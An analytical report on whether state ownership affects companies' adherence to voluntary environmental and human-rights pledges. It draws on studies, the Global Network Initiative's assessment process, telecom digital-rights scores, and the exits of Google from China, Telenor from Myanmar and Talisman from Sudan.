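Hsu and colleagues favour what they call the social view, in which governments use ownership to correct harms that markets ignore. They found state-owned firms' advantage in emerging economies but not in developed ones. It was larger in oil and gas and in countries with insecure energy supplies or neighbours in conflict, and smaller for firms that sold more abroad. Ownership by foreign governments or by sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, had no such effect. It also made no difference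 whether the ruling party was left-wing or the chief executive had political connections, which counts against the idea that politicians were using the firms to advance their own careers.

Much of this suggests a government looking after its own interests. A government worried about fuel imports wants efficient companies, whatever it thinks about corporate responsibility in general, and has less reason to care about pollution in other countries.

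In the 2017 draft, the strictness of a country's environmental regulation made no difference to the effect of state ownership. The published version, *Leviathan Inc. and corporate environmental engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2023), uses data up to 2017 and instead reports a stronger effect where regulation is weak. It also reports that state-owned firms have a similar advantage on social issues, but none on the quality of corporate governance.

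The environmental result may not hold for human rights. Few governments want dirty air for its own sake, and smog affects officials too, but some governments want censorship and surveillance. An owner with enough influence to make a company cut its emissions can also make it hand over customer files. If owners improve conduct where they benefit from it, state ownership should make workplaces safer but weaken protection for privacy and free expression, at least under a government that restricts them. The higher social ratings are consistent with this, because they measure how well a firm earns the trust and loyalty of its workers, its customers and society, and a firm can do that while willingly censoring.

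### "Private" and "public" firms in the Global Compact

*Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (Li and Wu, 2020) examines pledges, which Hsu and colleagues did not study. It compares the number of harmful incidents at each firm before and after the firm joined the Global Compact. The counts come from RepRisk, a company that searches media, regulatory and commercial documents for environmental, social and governance problems, so they are better evidence of conduct than a company's own report. Private firms had significantly fewer incidents after joining, while public firms did not improve.

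"Public" here means listed on a stock exchange, not owned by the state. IEDP's *CSR*, a summary of the research for business readers, contrasts privately owned firms with "publicly traded" ones. State-owned firms could be in either group. If firms were sorted by listing alone, PetroChina would count as public, and COSCO's unlisted parent company would count as private although the Chinese state owns all of it. The result therefore can't show that firms free of state ownership keep their promises better.

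An early version of the study covered 6,420 companies that joined between 2007 and 2016. *Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility* (Kosdrosky, 2017) reports that the private ones reduced their negative impacts "by 6.3 percent per month". This probably means the monthly level was 6.3% lower after joining, since a 6.3% fall every month would more than halve the incidents within a year.

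Li and Wu attribute the difference to shareholders. Good conduct usually costs money now and pays off later, if at all, and managers of listed companies must justify the expense to investors who may not want to wait. Listed companies with well-known consumer brands did better, presumably because their customers punish bad behaviour. Li and Wu found that neither self-selection of better firms into the Compact nor uneven media coverage explained the gap. Berliner and Prakash's disappointing results for Compact members fit this account, because all the firms in their sample were listed.

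If impatient investors lead firms to break their pledges, a wholly state-owned firm might find its pledge easier to keep because the state can cover its losses, though its ministry may be impatient too. A listed state-owned firm may face pressure from both its investors and its ministry.

### What governments ask of the firms they own

Some governments give their firms quite detailed instructions on human rights. According to the 2016 Working Group report to the UN Human Rights Council, Sweden expects its state-owned companies to be role models, and puts specialists in sustainable business on the team that oversees each one. The teams use an assessment tool with human-rights criteria, and the results influence how the government monitors the company and whom it nominates to the board. Chile appoints auditors to check whether boards and chief executives have met their social-responsibility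 goals.

OECD's *The role of the state in advancing sustainability in SOEs* (state-owned enterprises) reports that Finland, Norway and Sweden refer to both the UN Guiding Principles and the Global Compact in their ownership policies. For state-owned companies in these countries, the Compact's principles are partly an instruction from the owner, and a manager who ignores them may have to explain why to the people who choose the board.

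Instructions do not guarantee good conduct, even in countries with strong policies. In 2013 Norway's complaints body for multinational companies criticised Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the country's pension fund, for not co-operating with a complaint about its investment in the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. The complaints body called this "particularly regrettable" because Norwegians expected better of state-owned enterprises. The fund manager is a state investor, not an ordinary state-owned company, but the case shows that one part of a government can fail to follow standards that another part promotes. In March 2016 the fund manager published human-rights expectations for the companies it invests in.

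Evidence on how far state-owned firms follow human-rights standards is patchy. The Working Group cites a survey in which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaigning organisation, asked 180 companies about their human-rights commitments in 2014 and 2015. State-owned firms were the least responsive. That fits the expectation that they worry less about their reputations, but a company that ignores a questionnaire may still respect human rights. The Working Group also noted that company rankings rarely separate state-owned firms from private ones, which made the record of state-owned firms difficult to judge.

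The OECD has better figures on climate. Its *Sustainability and state ownership* (2024) reports that 92% of a sample of 479 listed state-owned firms published some sustainability information in 2022. But only 51% disclosed emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought, and only 23% disclosed emissions from their supply chains and products. Only 8 of the 31 governments surveyed had written climate goals into their ownership policies. The sample includes no private firms, so it cannot show whether state ownership made disclosure better or worse.

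Two features of state-owned firms complicate any comparison of human-rights records. State-owned firms are common in industries such as oil and mining, and the OECD links their heightened human-rights risks partly to the sectors they work in. A simple count of abuses would therefore make them look worse even if they behaved as well as private firms in the same industry. State-owned firms can also sometimes claim the state's legal immunity when victims sue. The Working Group wants governments to minimize such claims because they can leave victims without a remedy. Immunity also removes one of the penalties that might hold a firm to its promises.

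### Two members of the Voluntary Principles

Governments own many oil, gas and mining companies, but few of these companies had joined the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights by 2016. The Working Group counted only two state-owned members that year and urged governments to encourage more to join. Whelan and Muthuri also found that the companies under SASAC generally stayed out of the initiative. With so few state-owned members, even a complete record of expulsions and departures would show almost nothing about the effect of ownership.

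Equinor, the Norwegian oil company called Statoil until 2018, is the initiative's best-known state-owned member. The Norwegian state owns about two-thirds of it and also takes part in the initiative as a government. As an owner, Norway expects its companies to respect human rights in everything they do, including their dealings with suppliers and business partners.

Equinor therefore has an owner that wants it to keep its human-rights pledge. Pressure to break the pledge would more likely come from a host government whose soldiers or police guard the company's sites. A good record would support the view that a committed owner can help a firm resist pressure from a host government, but it would be little evidence of what Equinor would do if the Norwegian government asked it to break the pledge.

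Members report every year on how they apply the principles, but here too most of the information comes from the companies. A company can easily count the guards it has trained, while outsiders have much more trouble finding out how those guards treated protesters at a remote mine.

### Who signs, and what the owner wants

State-owned firms seldom decide entirely for themselves whether to join an initiative, and this can distort a comparison of signatories. Suppose 100 state-owned firms and 100 private firms could sign a pledge, but only 20 of the state-owned firms have governments that support it. Those 20 sign, and 16 keep the pledge. Of the private firms, 50 sign and 30 keep it. State-owned signatories then have the better record, at 80% against 60%, but only because the firms whose governments didn't support the pledge never signed. Out of all 100 firms in each group, 16 state-owned firms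 signed and kept the pledge, compared with 30 private ones.

The distortion can also make state-owned firms look worse than private ones. A government that wants to look good abroad may tell all its firms to sign, whether or not their managers intend to change anything. SASAC's guidelines present social responsibility partly as a way to spread China's image "as a responsible nation". State-owned firms that signed for this reason would then be compared with private firms that had volunteered. Li and Wu's checks on selection do not settle the matter, because they concern the gap between listed and unlisted firms.

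The owner's attitude to a particular right seems to predict a firm's conduct better than state ownership does. It explains why environmental gains occurred where governments stood to benefit most from them, and why Chinese firms that wrote at length about working conditions did not mention strikes. Whelan and Muthuri concluded that states can "pick and choose" which rights their companies respect.

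China's attitude also varies with the subject. A Chinese metals and minerals trade chamber with many state-owned members has issued guidelines under which mining companies should observe the UN Guiding Principles throughout a project, including abroad. Respecting the rights of villagers near a foreign mine doesn't threaten the Party's control at home, and it may reassure foreign buyers.

State-owned firms may do better than private ones where their owner approves of what was pledged and worse where it disapproves, but the evidence is uneven. Support for the first claim comes from thousands of firms and some emissions data, though it concerns the environment. Support for the second comes mostly from what 44 firms in one country wrote about themselves. A proper test would compare state-owned and private signatories from the same country and industry, counting incidents separately for rights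 that the government supports and rights that it restricts. RepRisk's records might make this possible, although journalists and campaigners are least able to document abuses where governments restrict their work.

Such a test might also show that a firm's home government matters more than who owns the firm. Whelan and Muthuri suggest that if the Chinese state can steer what its own companies report, it can perhaps steer other businesses too. SASAC does not oversee private Chinese firms, but they have the same reasons as state-owned ones to avoid writing about strikes.

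## What did the Global Network Initiative do when governments demanded censorship or data?

Most of the evidence on state-owned firms comes from what companies publish about themselves. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) provides more direct evidence of what companies do, because outside assessors read its members' internal documents and ask staff how they handled particular government demands. GNI has given companies a procedure for handling those demands, which has sometimes led them to refuse. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, and the assessors cannot see secret orders, including those from the American government.

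### What members promise

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, helped negotiate GNI's creation. In a letter five years after the launch, EFF (2013) recalled that trust between internet companies and human-rights groups had hit an all-time low in 2006. Yahoo and Google, both private American companies, had been answering to the government of a host country, China. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about a prominent journalist, Shi Tao, which led to his arrest and conviction. Google was censoring its Chinese search engine, which it later withdrew from the mainland.

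The founders of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) wanted to know how far a company can operate responsibly in a country whose laws conflict with its users' rights. GNI's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* says members should obey local law but honour users' rights "to the greatest extent possible", which closely follows Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles.

*The GNI Principles at Work*, the Global Network Initiative's public report on the 2021/22 assessments, describes how companies handle government demands. They ask governments to put demands in writing and explain the legal basis. They interpret each demand narrowly and, where the law allows, keep a record of it, even if an official made it orally in an emergency. If a demand looks unlawful or too broad, the company can ask the government to change it, seek help from other authorities or campaigners,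 go to court, or refuse. GNI does not expect members to sue every time, and they may consider the cost, the severity of the case and the chance of winning.

A member can therefore keep its promise and still hand over a dissident's emails. If Yahoo had followed this procedure in Shi Tao's case, it would have asked for a written demand and might have disclosed less, but Chinese law might still have required enough to identify him. Members should also assess the likely effects on human rights before they enter a country that restricts expression or privacy. An honest assessment might have led Yahoo not to store its users' emails in China, which might have protected him better.

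GNI does not tell members which countries to enter or leave. Some members have said publicly that they can do more for human rights in the long run by staying in a difficult country.

The GNI pledge allows for local law, so a censorship order alone does not override it. The government would have to stop the company from following the pledge's procedure, for instance by threatening its local staff into complying immediately. The pledge is therefore easier to keep than an AI developer's promise to withhold a dangerous model, which a government order to release it would directly contradict.

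### How an assessment works

A new member assesses itself after its first year. Independent assessments follow every two to three years, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*.

The company chooses its own assessor from a pool that GNI's board has accredited. In 2021/22 the pool contained 11 organisations, and companies picked six of them, including the law firm Foley Hoag and a branch of the accountancy firm Deloitte. The company and the assessor agree on the cost and timetable, so an assessor who hopes for repeat business has some reason to be lenient. GNI limits gifts and fees, and for 12 months afterwards the people who did the work may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. Assessments are two or three years apart, so that ban alone would not stop the same people from doing the next one.

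The assessor first checks whether the company has suitable policies, training and lines of responsibility, then reviews specific cases, usually eight, to see how the company applied its policies. GNI's campaigners, academics and investors suggest cases, but the company and the assessor settle the final list. If they leave out a suggested case, the report has to give the reason. In 2021/22, 68 of the 88 cases were chosen in response to suggestions from these outside members.

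The assessor spends up to six months reading documents and interviewing staff. The company may write parts of the first draft, in which case the assessor has to verify the facts. The company can then point out errors and ask the assessor to remove confidential material, and it sees the final draft before the board does. A law firm also checks the report for antitrust problems, because the company's competitors sit on GNI's board.

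The board decides whether the company has passed. In 2021/22 it had 22 members, 10 from companies and 12 from the other groups. The assessor tells the board whether the company provided enough information, answers questions and leaves the room. The company's representatives then answer questions and leave before the board votes in secret. In the current round, an Accountability Committee makes an initial finding before the board considers it.

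A company has to publish the outcome within six months of GNI's public report and tell the board within a year what it has done about any recommendations. If the board finds against a company, the board can set corrective steps, put the company under special review and eventually expel it.

This is far stricter than the early Responsible Care programme or the Global Compact. The 12 board members from outside industry resemble the "informed outsiders" that King and Lenox thought should be behind any sanction, although these members know only what the assessor and the company tell them.

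### What a pass means

The Global Network Initiative announced that five companies were "compliant", by which it meant that they were making good-faith efforts to implement the principles and to improve over time (Global Network Initiative, 2016). A company with serious gaps can pass if it is working on them. The assessment uses individual cases to illustrate how a company's system works and does not judge whether the company handled them correctly.

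The first round of company assessments, reported in 2013/14, found that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were all making good-faith efforts (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Global Network Initiative report on Google, Microsoft, Yahoo!*). The 2015/16 round added Facebook and LinkedIn and examined 59 cases. The 2018/19 round covered 11 companies, including telecom operators and the equipment maker Nokia. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* describes the results as progress. The 2021/22 round also covered 11 companies, with 88 cases and 114 interviews, and all 11 passed (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*, 2023).

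A fifth round of assessments is under way, and six companies completed theirs in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African telecom operator MTN and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. According to *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026), assessors praised Zoom's system for handling government requests but recommended that it create a dedicated human-rights function under senior management. All 11 companies in the previous round already had one. They also praised MTN's handbook on digital rights but advised the company to simplify it for regional staff who were not experts.

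Such advice is probably useful to a company that wants to improve, but it is weaker evidence that members resist governments when doing so could harm them. A series of passing results does not add much, because the published results are consistent with either conscientious members or a standard that is hard to fail.

Part of the difficulty is that assessors review only a few of the thousands of relevant demands a company may receive during an assessment period. If a company mishandled 40 of 4,000 demands, an assessor who drew eight at random would have about an 8% chance of finding at least one mishandled demand. The actual chance may be higher because campaigners suggest cases they already suspect went wrong, but they can only suggest cases they have heard of. GNI warns readers not to draw conclusions about all of a company's requests from the few that assessors review.

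Companies can also withhold material from the assessor to protect legal advice, users' privacy or trade secrets, or because the law forbids disclosure. Leaving out legal advice is serious because a company's lawyers often decide whether it will contest a demand. A memo from them might show that the company had a strong case and gave in anyway.

The public sees much less than the assessor does because GNI keeps the individual reports confidential, combines cases in its public summaries and removes the names from many of them. Users will therefore seldom find out whether a particular company handed over a particular person's data.

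GNI has a reasonable defence of this. Companies talk more openly about sensitive cases if they know governments will not read the transcript, and a detailed account of how a company resists demands would help officials write demands that are harder to resist. Assessors must also report whether they saw enough, and in 2021/22 all of them said they had. Where they could not review a document, they interviewed senior managers, obtained written answers or read material on an employee's screen. GNI adds that no board could check every request to companies with billions of users.

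Some evidence suggests that the procedure makes a difference. GNI's account of the 59 cases in 2015/16 includes demands that companies questioned or challenged, sometimes in local courts, and then refused in full or in part. A company with no procedure might have complied. But GNI does not say how many demands companies refused, and a company might have fought some of them without belonging to any initiative.

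### Secret orders and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's departure

GNI's defence works best against demands that a company is free to discuss. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. The EFF, a founding member of GNI, resigned on 10 October that year.

The EFF's main complaint was that companies could not talk about secret orders they had received from the US government. Members were supposed to tell one another frankly how well their systems protected users, but the EFF no longer felt able to put its name to joint statements based on what it heard. It also did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover security weaknesses that a government had created in secret.

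In its letter, the EFF credited GNI with making the companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many major companies had begun to publish reports on government requests. It also accepted that many people in the industry disliked the government's interference. GNI had said that its member companies wanted permission to disclose more.

GNI's corporate members at the time included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. All were private companies based in a democracy with independent courts, but their government could still prevent them from telling their partners in the initiative what they had done. A government can therefore put part of a firm's conduct beyond the reach of a voluntary pledge without owning the firm.

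The EFF's resignation shows that secrecy had made GNI's monitoring ineffective, but the letter does not establish that any member broke its promise. The EFF wrote of compromises that companies "may be forced to make", and a company could have received a secret order, contested it in a closed court and lost, all in keeping with GNI's principles. Secrecy also means that a company gains less reputation from keeping the pledge, because it cannot tell its customers that it fought a secret order. Without effective monitoring or much reputation to gain, little except the managers' own convictions holds the company to its word.

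GNI's report on the 2021/22 round still lists National Security Letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act as examples of what companies may be unable to disclose. GNI says that its founders knew about such limits from the start. That is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but the limits mean that a pass has never covered secret demands from the U.S. government, which has more power over GNI's largest members than any other government.

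The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, whose founders had taken part in the original negotiations, also left GNI. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), it complained that the board had retreated over the previous year from examining whether companies met GNI's standards. Members also disagreed about what anyone could reasonably expect of a company facing government demands. GNI's annual budget was well under $1 million, which the centre thought too little for GNI's most basic work. The centre's immediate reason for leaving was the terms on which GNI was about to admit a group of telecom companies.

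### Telecom operators with state shareholders

Seven telecom companies became observers in the Global Network Initiative in February 2016, the first step towards full membership. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Network Initiative and Telecommunications Industry Dialogue join forces*, they included Telenor of Norway, TeliaSonera of Sweden (now Telia) and Orange of France, all of which have large state shareholders.

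Telenor is state-owned, because Norway's government holds a majority of its shares (Sharing4Good, *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale*). Sweden is Telia's largest shareholder, with roughly two-fifths of the shares, and the French state and its public investment bank together own a little under a quarter of Orange. Telia and Orange are better described as state-linked, although Telia would count as state-owned under the 25% threshold in Hsu and colleagues' environmental study.

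All three took part in the 2018/19 round and passed the 2021/22 round, in which assessors examined seven cases at Telenor and eight at each of the other two. They were due for assessment again in the current round, but none was among the six companies assessed in 2025. GNI will publish the results of the 2026 assessments in 2027, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026).

Private members also passed in 2021/22, so these results cannot show whether a state shareholder helps or hurts. A better source is Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores technology and telecom companies on the policies and data they publish. In 2026 it examined how 12 large telecom operators handle government orders to shut down their networks. All 12 acknowledged that they might have to comply. According to the group's *Executive Summary* (2026), only Telefónica, Telenor and Vodafone committed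 to pushing back against orders they considered inappropriate. Only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor published figures on how often they complied.

Telenor, which is majority state-owned, is the only current GNI member on either list. The other companies listed are former members, according to Ranking Digital Rights. Orange, a current member, is on neither list. GNI may have encouraged this openness, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to join.

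Like Equinor, Telenor probably faces its hardest demands from host governments. Its owner, the Norwegian state, gains nothing when a foreign government shuts down a network. Norwegian ministers also answer to a parliament, where a committee has moved towards an inquiry into the government's involvement in Telenor's business in Myanmar. The state may therefore prefer that Telenor resist such demands.

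If the Norwegian authorities wanted a customer's data, Telenor would be in much the same position as the American firms in the EFF's letter, except that the Norwegian government also owns most of the company.

A democratic owner's influence can also weaken in a joint business abroad. Telenor and the Malaysian group Axiata jointly oversee the Malaysian operator CelcomDigi. In 2024 CelcomDigi said that, at the Malaysian government's request, it would block all text messages containing web links or personal information. Ranking Digital Rights found that the company never disclosed how many messages it blocked. Stopping fraud may be a good reason for such a rule, but outsiders need figures to judge whether the blocking went beyond that purpose.

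### GNI members and Gulf operators compared

GNI has not assessed any Chinese or Gulf state operator or scheduled one for assessment. The unassessed operators include Ooredoo, which the government of Qatar controls, and e&, the state-owned Emirati operator known until 2022 as Etisalat.

The table gives nine of the 12 overall scores from the 2026 Ranking Digital Rights index, as listed in Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* (2026) and in Ranking Digital Rights' company profiles. The maximum score is 100. Telia was not among the 12 companies.

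| Operator and home country | Relationship to GNI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Telefónica, Spain | Left in 2022 | 57 |
| MTN, South Africa | Assessed in 2025, since reported to have left | 42 |
| América Móvil, Mexico | Not among assessed companies | 41 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Germany | Not among assessed companies | 40 |
| Vodafone, United Kingdom | Left in 2024–25 | 39 |
| Telenor, Norway | Member | 38 |
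| Orange, France | Member | 36 |
| e&, United Arab Emirates | Not among assessed companies | 21 |
| Ooredoo, Qatar | Not among assessed companies | 14 |

The two continuing members average 37, and the two Gulf operators average 17.5. But América Móvil and Deutsche Telekom, which did not take part in GNI's assessments, both scored higher than either member, so membership does not explain the gap well. State ownership alone does not explain it either, because Telenor scored nearly twice as much as e&, and the German state is a large shareholder in Deutsche Telekom.

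The home country looks more important, partly because of how the index works. For these firms, Ranking Digital Rights combines the parent company's policies with those of its operating company in the home market (Telenor Norway, Orange France, e& UAE and Ooredoo Qatar). The scores therefore compare what companies publish under very different governments. Isolating the effect of ownership would require a private operator in Qatar or a Gulf-owned one in Norway.

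Bharti Airtel, a private Indian company, scored slightly lower on freedom of expression than Ooredoo, which scored only 6%. Private ownership evidently does not guarantee openness about censorship.

The law does not fully explain the Gulf operators' silence. In the UAE, refusing a government order to block content is a criminal offence. But e& does not disclose how it handles such orders or how often it complies, although Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* says in its profile of e& that no law prevents the company from doing so. An unwritten instruction from the owner, managers' caution or indifference could explain this, and outsiders cannot tell which.

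Both Gulf operators have improved since 2022, mostly on subjects that do not bring them into conflict with their governments. The overall score of e& rose from 13 to 21, and its governance score, which covers commitments, oversight and training, rose by more than 20 points to 39. It strengthened its commitment to privacy but made no explicit commitment to freedom of expression, where it still scored only 9. Ooredoo's overall score rose from 9 to 14. It published its first group-wide human-rights policy, but Ranking Digital Rights found that the policy did not explicitly include freedom of expression or privacy. Qatar has blocked the gaming platform Roblox since August 2025, and Ooredoo does not disclose how it responds to government requests to block services.

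This resembles the pattern that Whelan and Muthuri found in Chinese state-owned firms' reports. The Gulf operators are an extreme case of an industry-wide problem, though, since most operators in the index did badly on censorship. Vodafone, for example, scored 62 on governance and 24 on freedom of expression.

The index measures what companies publish, so an operator could score well and still obey every government order. Its researchers also give companies credit for taking part in initiatives such as GNI, so using the scores as evidence that GNI works is partly circular. GNI used them this way when it noted that its members had earned the highest scores in the 2019 edition.

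Some of the recent progress may be due to law. Orange gained nearly nine points, the largest increase of any operator, and was already subject to a French law on corporate due diligence before its 2021/22 assessment. Ranking Digital Rights thinks that European Union reporting rules may have encouraged better disclosure even among companies outside Europe. Anjum reports that Google built the requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act into risk procedures that GNI's principles had helped to shape. A home government can apparently strengthen a company's voluntary commitment by legislating on the same subject, even if it owns no shares in the company.

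### Who has left, and who has joined

GNI is growing, but it has lost some of its most important telecom members. It had 90 members when it reported on the 2021/22 round and 125 by the end of 2025, including 19 that joined that year. Members include academics, campaigning groups and investors as well as companies. AppLogic Networks, a network-technology company, became a full member in November 2026 after a year as an observer, according to Global Network Initiative's *News & Media Releases*.

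Telefónica left GNI in 2022, and Ranking Digital Rights reports that Vodafone and MTN followed in 2024–25. GNI lists MTN among the members that completed an assessment in 2025, which is consistent with that report if MTN left afterward. BT, which passed its assessment in 2021/22, is missing from GNI's list of companies due for the current round.

*Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment*, a page on Vodafone's website, now refers to the company's "previous membership". Vodafone promised to keep applying GNI's principles, so its later conduct is a small test of what membership adds. Ranking Digital Rights found that the company had since become less open about government demands for censorship. It no longer published the legal basis on which it might comply or gave examples of how it applied its policy.

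Vodafone's overall score fell only from 41 to 39, and it had already fallen by a point between 2020 and 2022, while the company was still a member. Part of the recent fall may reflect Vodafone losing the credit it got for belonging to GNI. The missing legal basis and examples are better evidence, because Vodafone could have kept publishing both after it left.

Vodafone also now has a state-owned shareholder, the Emirati company e&. It bought 9.8% of the group in 2022 and held 16.6% by December 2025. Under their agreement, e& can raise its stake to just under 25%, and at 20% it may add an executive to Vodafone's board. The British government was worried enough to order Vodafone to set up a national security committee. No published evidence links the stake to Vodafone's departure from GNI. But GNI's assessors would have been well placed to notice if e&, which discloses almost nothing about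 government demands, had begun to influence how Vodafone handles them.

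## What happens when a firm leaves a country or an initiative?

Google gave up censored search in mainland China in 2010. A firm that leaves a country in this way loses business there but can keep its pledge. Vodafone, by contrast, left GNI and carried on with its business. Leaving an initiative frees a firm from its pledge, or at least from the outsiders who check its compliance.

### Google and Chinese search

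On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it was no longer willing to censor its Chinese search engine, Google.cn. It accepted that it might have to close the site and its offices in China, according to the statement reprinted in Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010). Google also based its decision on attacks from China against itself and more than twenty other American companies, and on evidence that outsiders had been reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human-rights activists, according to its *A new approach to China* (2010).

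On 22 March Google began sending mainland users to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in simplified Chinese. A Chinese official responded that Google had broken a written promise to filter its results, made when it entered the market (*China Media Accuse Google of Breaking Promises*). Google had therefore promised Beijing something different from what it promised the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Google itself decided to leave, though a GNI assessor may review such decisions.

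State filters still stopped mainland users from opening many of the links they found, so the government now did the censoring that Google had done for it. In June officials threatened to revoke Google's operating licence. Google replaced the automatic redirection with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010).

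The obvious substitute was Baidu, a private Chinese company that already led the market. The internet-freedom campaigner Rebecca MacKinnon said in January 2010 that Baidu had consistently censored political results much more thoroughly than Google.cn, according to CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. Users who switched to Baidu therefore probably saw fewer political results. But Google.cn might not have stayed more open if Google had kept it running, because officials had been putting more pressure on the company throughout 2009.

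Google's refusal did not last either. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept reported that the company was building a censored search app for China, known internally as Dragonfly. Google remained a member of GNI throughout the project. Many employees protested, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

### Telenor and Myanmar

Telenor had about 18 million users in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. According to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025), the company complied with 86% of the authorities' requests for customer records in 2019 and 94% in 2020. After the coup it complied with every request. It received 153 requests in 2021, up from 97 the year before, and each could cover several people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK put the total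 at about 1,300 customers. Telenor also stopped publishing the orders it received, after learning that disclosure could endanger its staff.

Telenor installed equipment for listening to calls in real time and made it ready for use, but refused to switch it on. European and Norwegian sanctions covered the equipment, so the company had a legal reason to refuse as well as its own policy. It has since acknowledged that it would probably have given in if the army had threatened its employees.

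Telenor decided it could not stay in Myanmar. It considered handing back its licence or switching off the network, but chose to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. When it announced the sale in July 2021, it argued that the deal would leave Myanmar with an operator independent of the army. The junta then insisted on a local majority owner, and M1 brought in Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with known ties to the military. Telenor had known since November 2021 that this was likely, and it completed the sale on 25 March 2022.

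The new owners received the stored customer data and the interception equipment. Telenor gave a credible explanation for not deleting the data. It said the data centre was under martial law, deletion would have taken time, and employees caught doing it could have faced execution. It is harder to see why Telenor did not ask M1 for any contractual promises on human rights. A later study funded by Telenor advised people to assume that interception was active on all four of Myanmar's mobile networks, so the new owners had probably activated the equipment, which Telenor had refused to do.

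In July 2021, eight months before Telenor completed the sale of its Myanmar business, the Dutch research group SOMO complained on behalf of 474 Myanmar organisations. The complaint went to Norway's National Contact Point, which handles complaints against multinational companies under OECD guidelines. It can mediate and publish findings but cannot order compensation. Telenor asked for mediation to be delayed, citing the safety of its staff, and it did not begin until June 2022, after the customer data had passed to the buyer. Mediation ended in 2024 without full agreement. The complainants wanted Telenor to pay $180 million, or $10 per former customer, into a fund for digital security.

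In December 2025 the Norwegian National Contact Point found that Telenor's checks had not matched the risks. It found that before the coup Telenor had no plan for leaving, that it did not properly reassess the sale when the local partner appeared, and that it always put its employees' safety ahead of its customers'. The contact point thought the danger to staff had probably not ruled out every measure to protect customers. But it had not seen Telenor's full assessments of that danger, which the company said it could not safely share. Telenor (2025) rejected several of the conclusions.

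In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit filed a class action against Telenor on behalf of 1,253 customers, seeking 100,000 kroner (about €9,000) for each. One plaintiff is the widow of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament. The authorities arrested him a few weeks after Telenor handed over his data, and later hanged him. A district court allowed the case to proceed in September, and Telenor appealed (Hasselgård and Nordahl, 2026, *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*). No court has yet decided whether Telenor is liable. The contact point could not connect the data to any particular arrest, though it thought the data had probably helped the army identify people.

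Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters on 15 September 2026. They suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity and of breaking sanctions by transferring the surveillance equipment without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Telenor replied that it had "no real choice", because its employees risked prison, torture or death. A legal expert interviewed in Seglsten's *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år* (2026) expects the investigation to take years.

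Norway's government owns 53.97% of Telenor, and its foreign ministry filed one of the criminal complaints over sanctions. But Digi.no's *Listhaug ber regjeringen svare etter Telenor-siktelse* reports that the government has repeatedly refused to show parliament what it discussed with the company as its owner. Until those records are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the state encouraged the sale, questioned it or left it to the board. A parliamentary committee opened a formal inquiry in December 2025. The government had a detailed human-rights policy as an owner, but it did not get Telenor to refuse a single request for data after the coup. It is doubtful that any owner could have done so safely while the army could reach the staff.

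### Talisman and Sudan

Talisman Energy, a private Canadian company, bought a quarter of Sudan's largest oil project in October 1998, during a civil war. The investment was very profitable. According to Kobrin's *Oil and Politics* (2004), by August 2000 the company expected that year's income to be four times the previous year's. Human-rights groups argued that the project helped drive people from their land and that the government was buying weapons with the revenue.

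Talisman agreed in October 2002 to sell its share to the overseas arm of ONGC, India's state-owned oil company. The sale closed in March 2003 for about $771 million. The chief executive, Jim Buckee, called the project excellent but said the controversy was distracting attention from the company's other assets (Energy News Bulletin, *Canadian oil giant exits African war zone*). Talisman left because criticism, including heavy pressure from the United States, had made staying unattractive, so it would be generous to say that it left to keep a promise.

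Talisman easily found a buyer in ONGC. Talisman's largest partner, with 40%, was China National Petroleum Corporation, and the others were the state oil companies of Malaysia and Sudan. According to MEED, the partners held up the deal by threatening to use their right to buy the stake first. Sudan's government did not want the existing foreign partners to increase their stakes, and its energy minister said he was satisfied with ONGC. After campaigners drove out Talisman, the only private company in the project, state-owned companies held all of it.

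### Did the successors make things worse?

There is good evidence in all three cases that another firm took the departing firm's place, but little evidence of what effect this had. Showing that a departure made conditions worse requires knowing how the firm would have behaved if it had stayed. Telenor, for example, might have activated the interception equipment under threat had it stayed. In Sudan, the government and southern rebels signed a peace agreement in January 2005, so a simple comparison of the years before and after the sale might credit ONGC with an improvement it had no part in.

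The successors were less exposed to the pressures that had influenced the original firms. A campaign aimed at North American shareholders could hurt Talisman's share price, but it had much less effect on a company controlled by the Indian government. Shwe Byain Phyu had more to gain from pleasing the generals than from reassuring customers.

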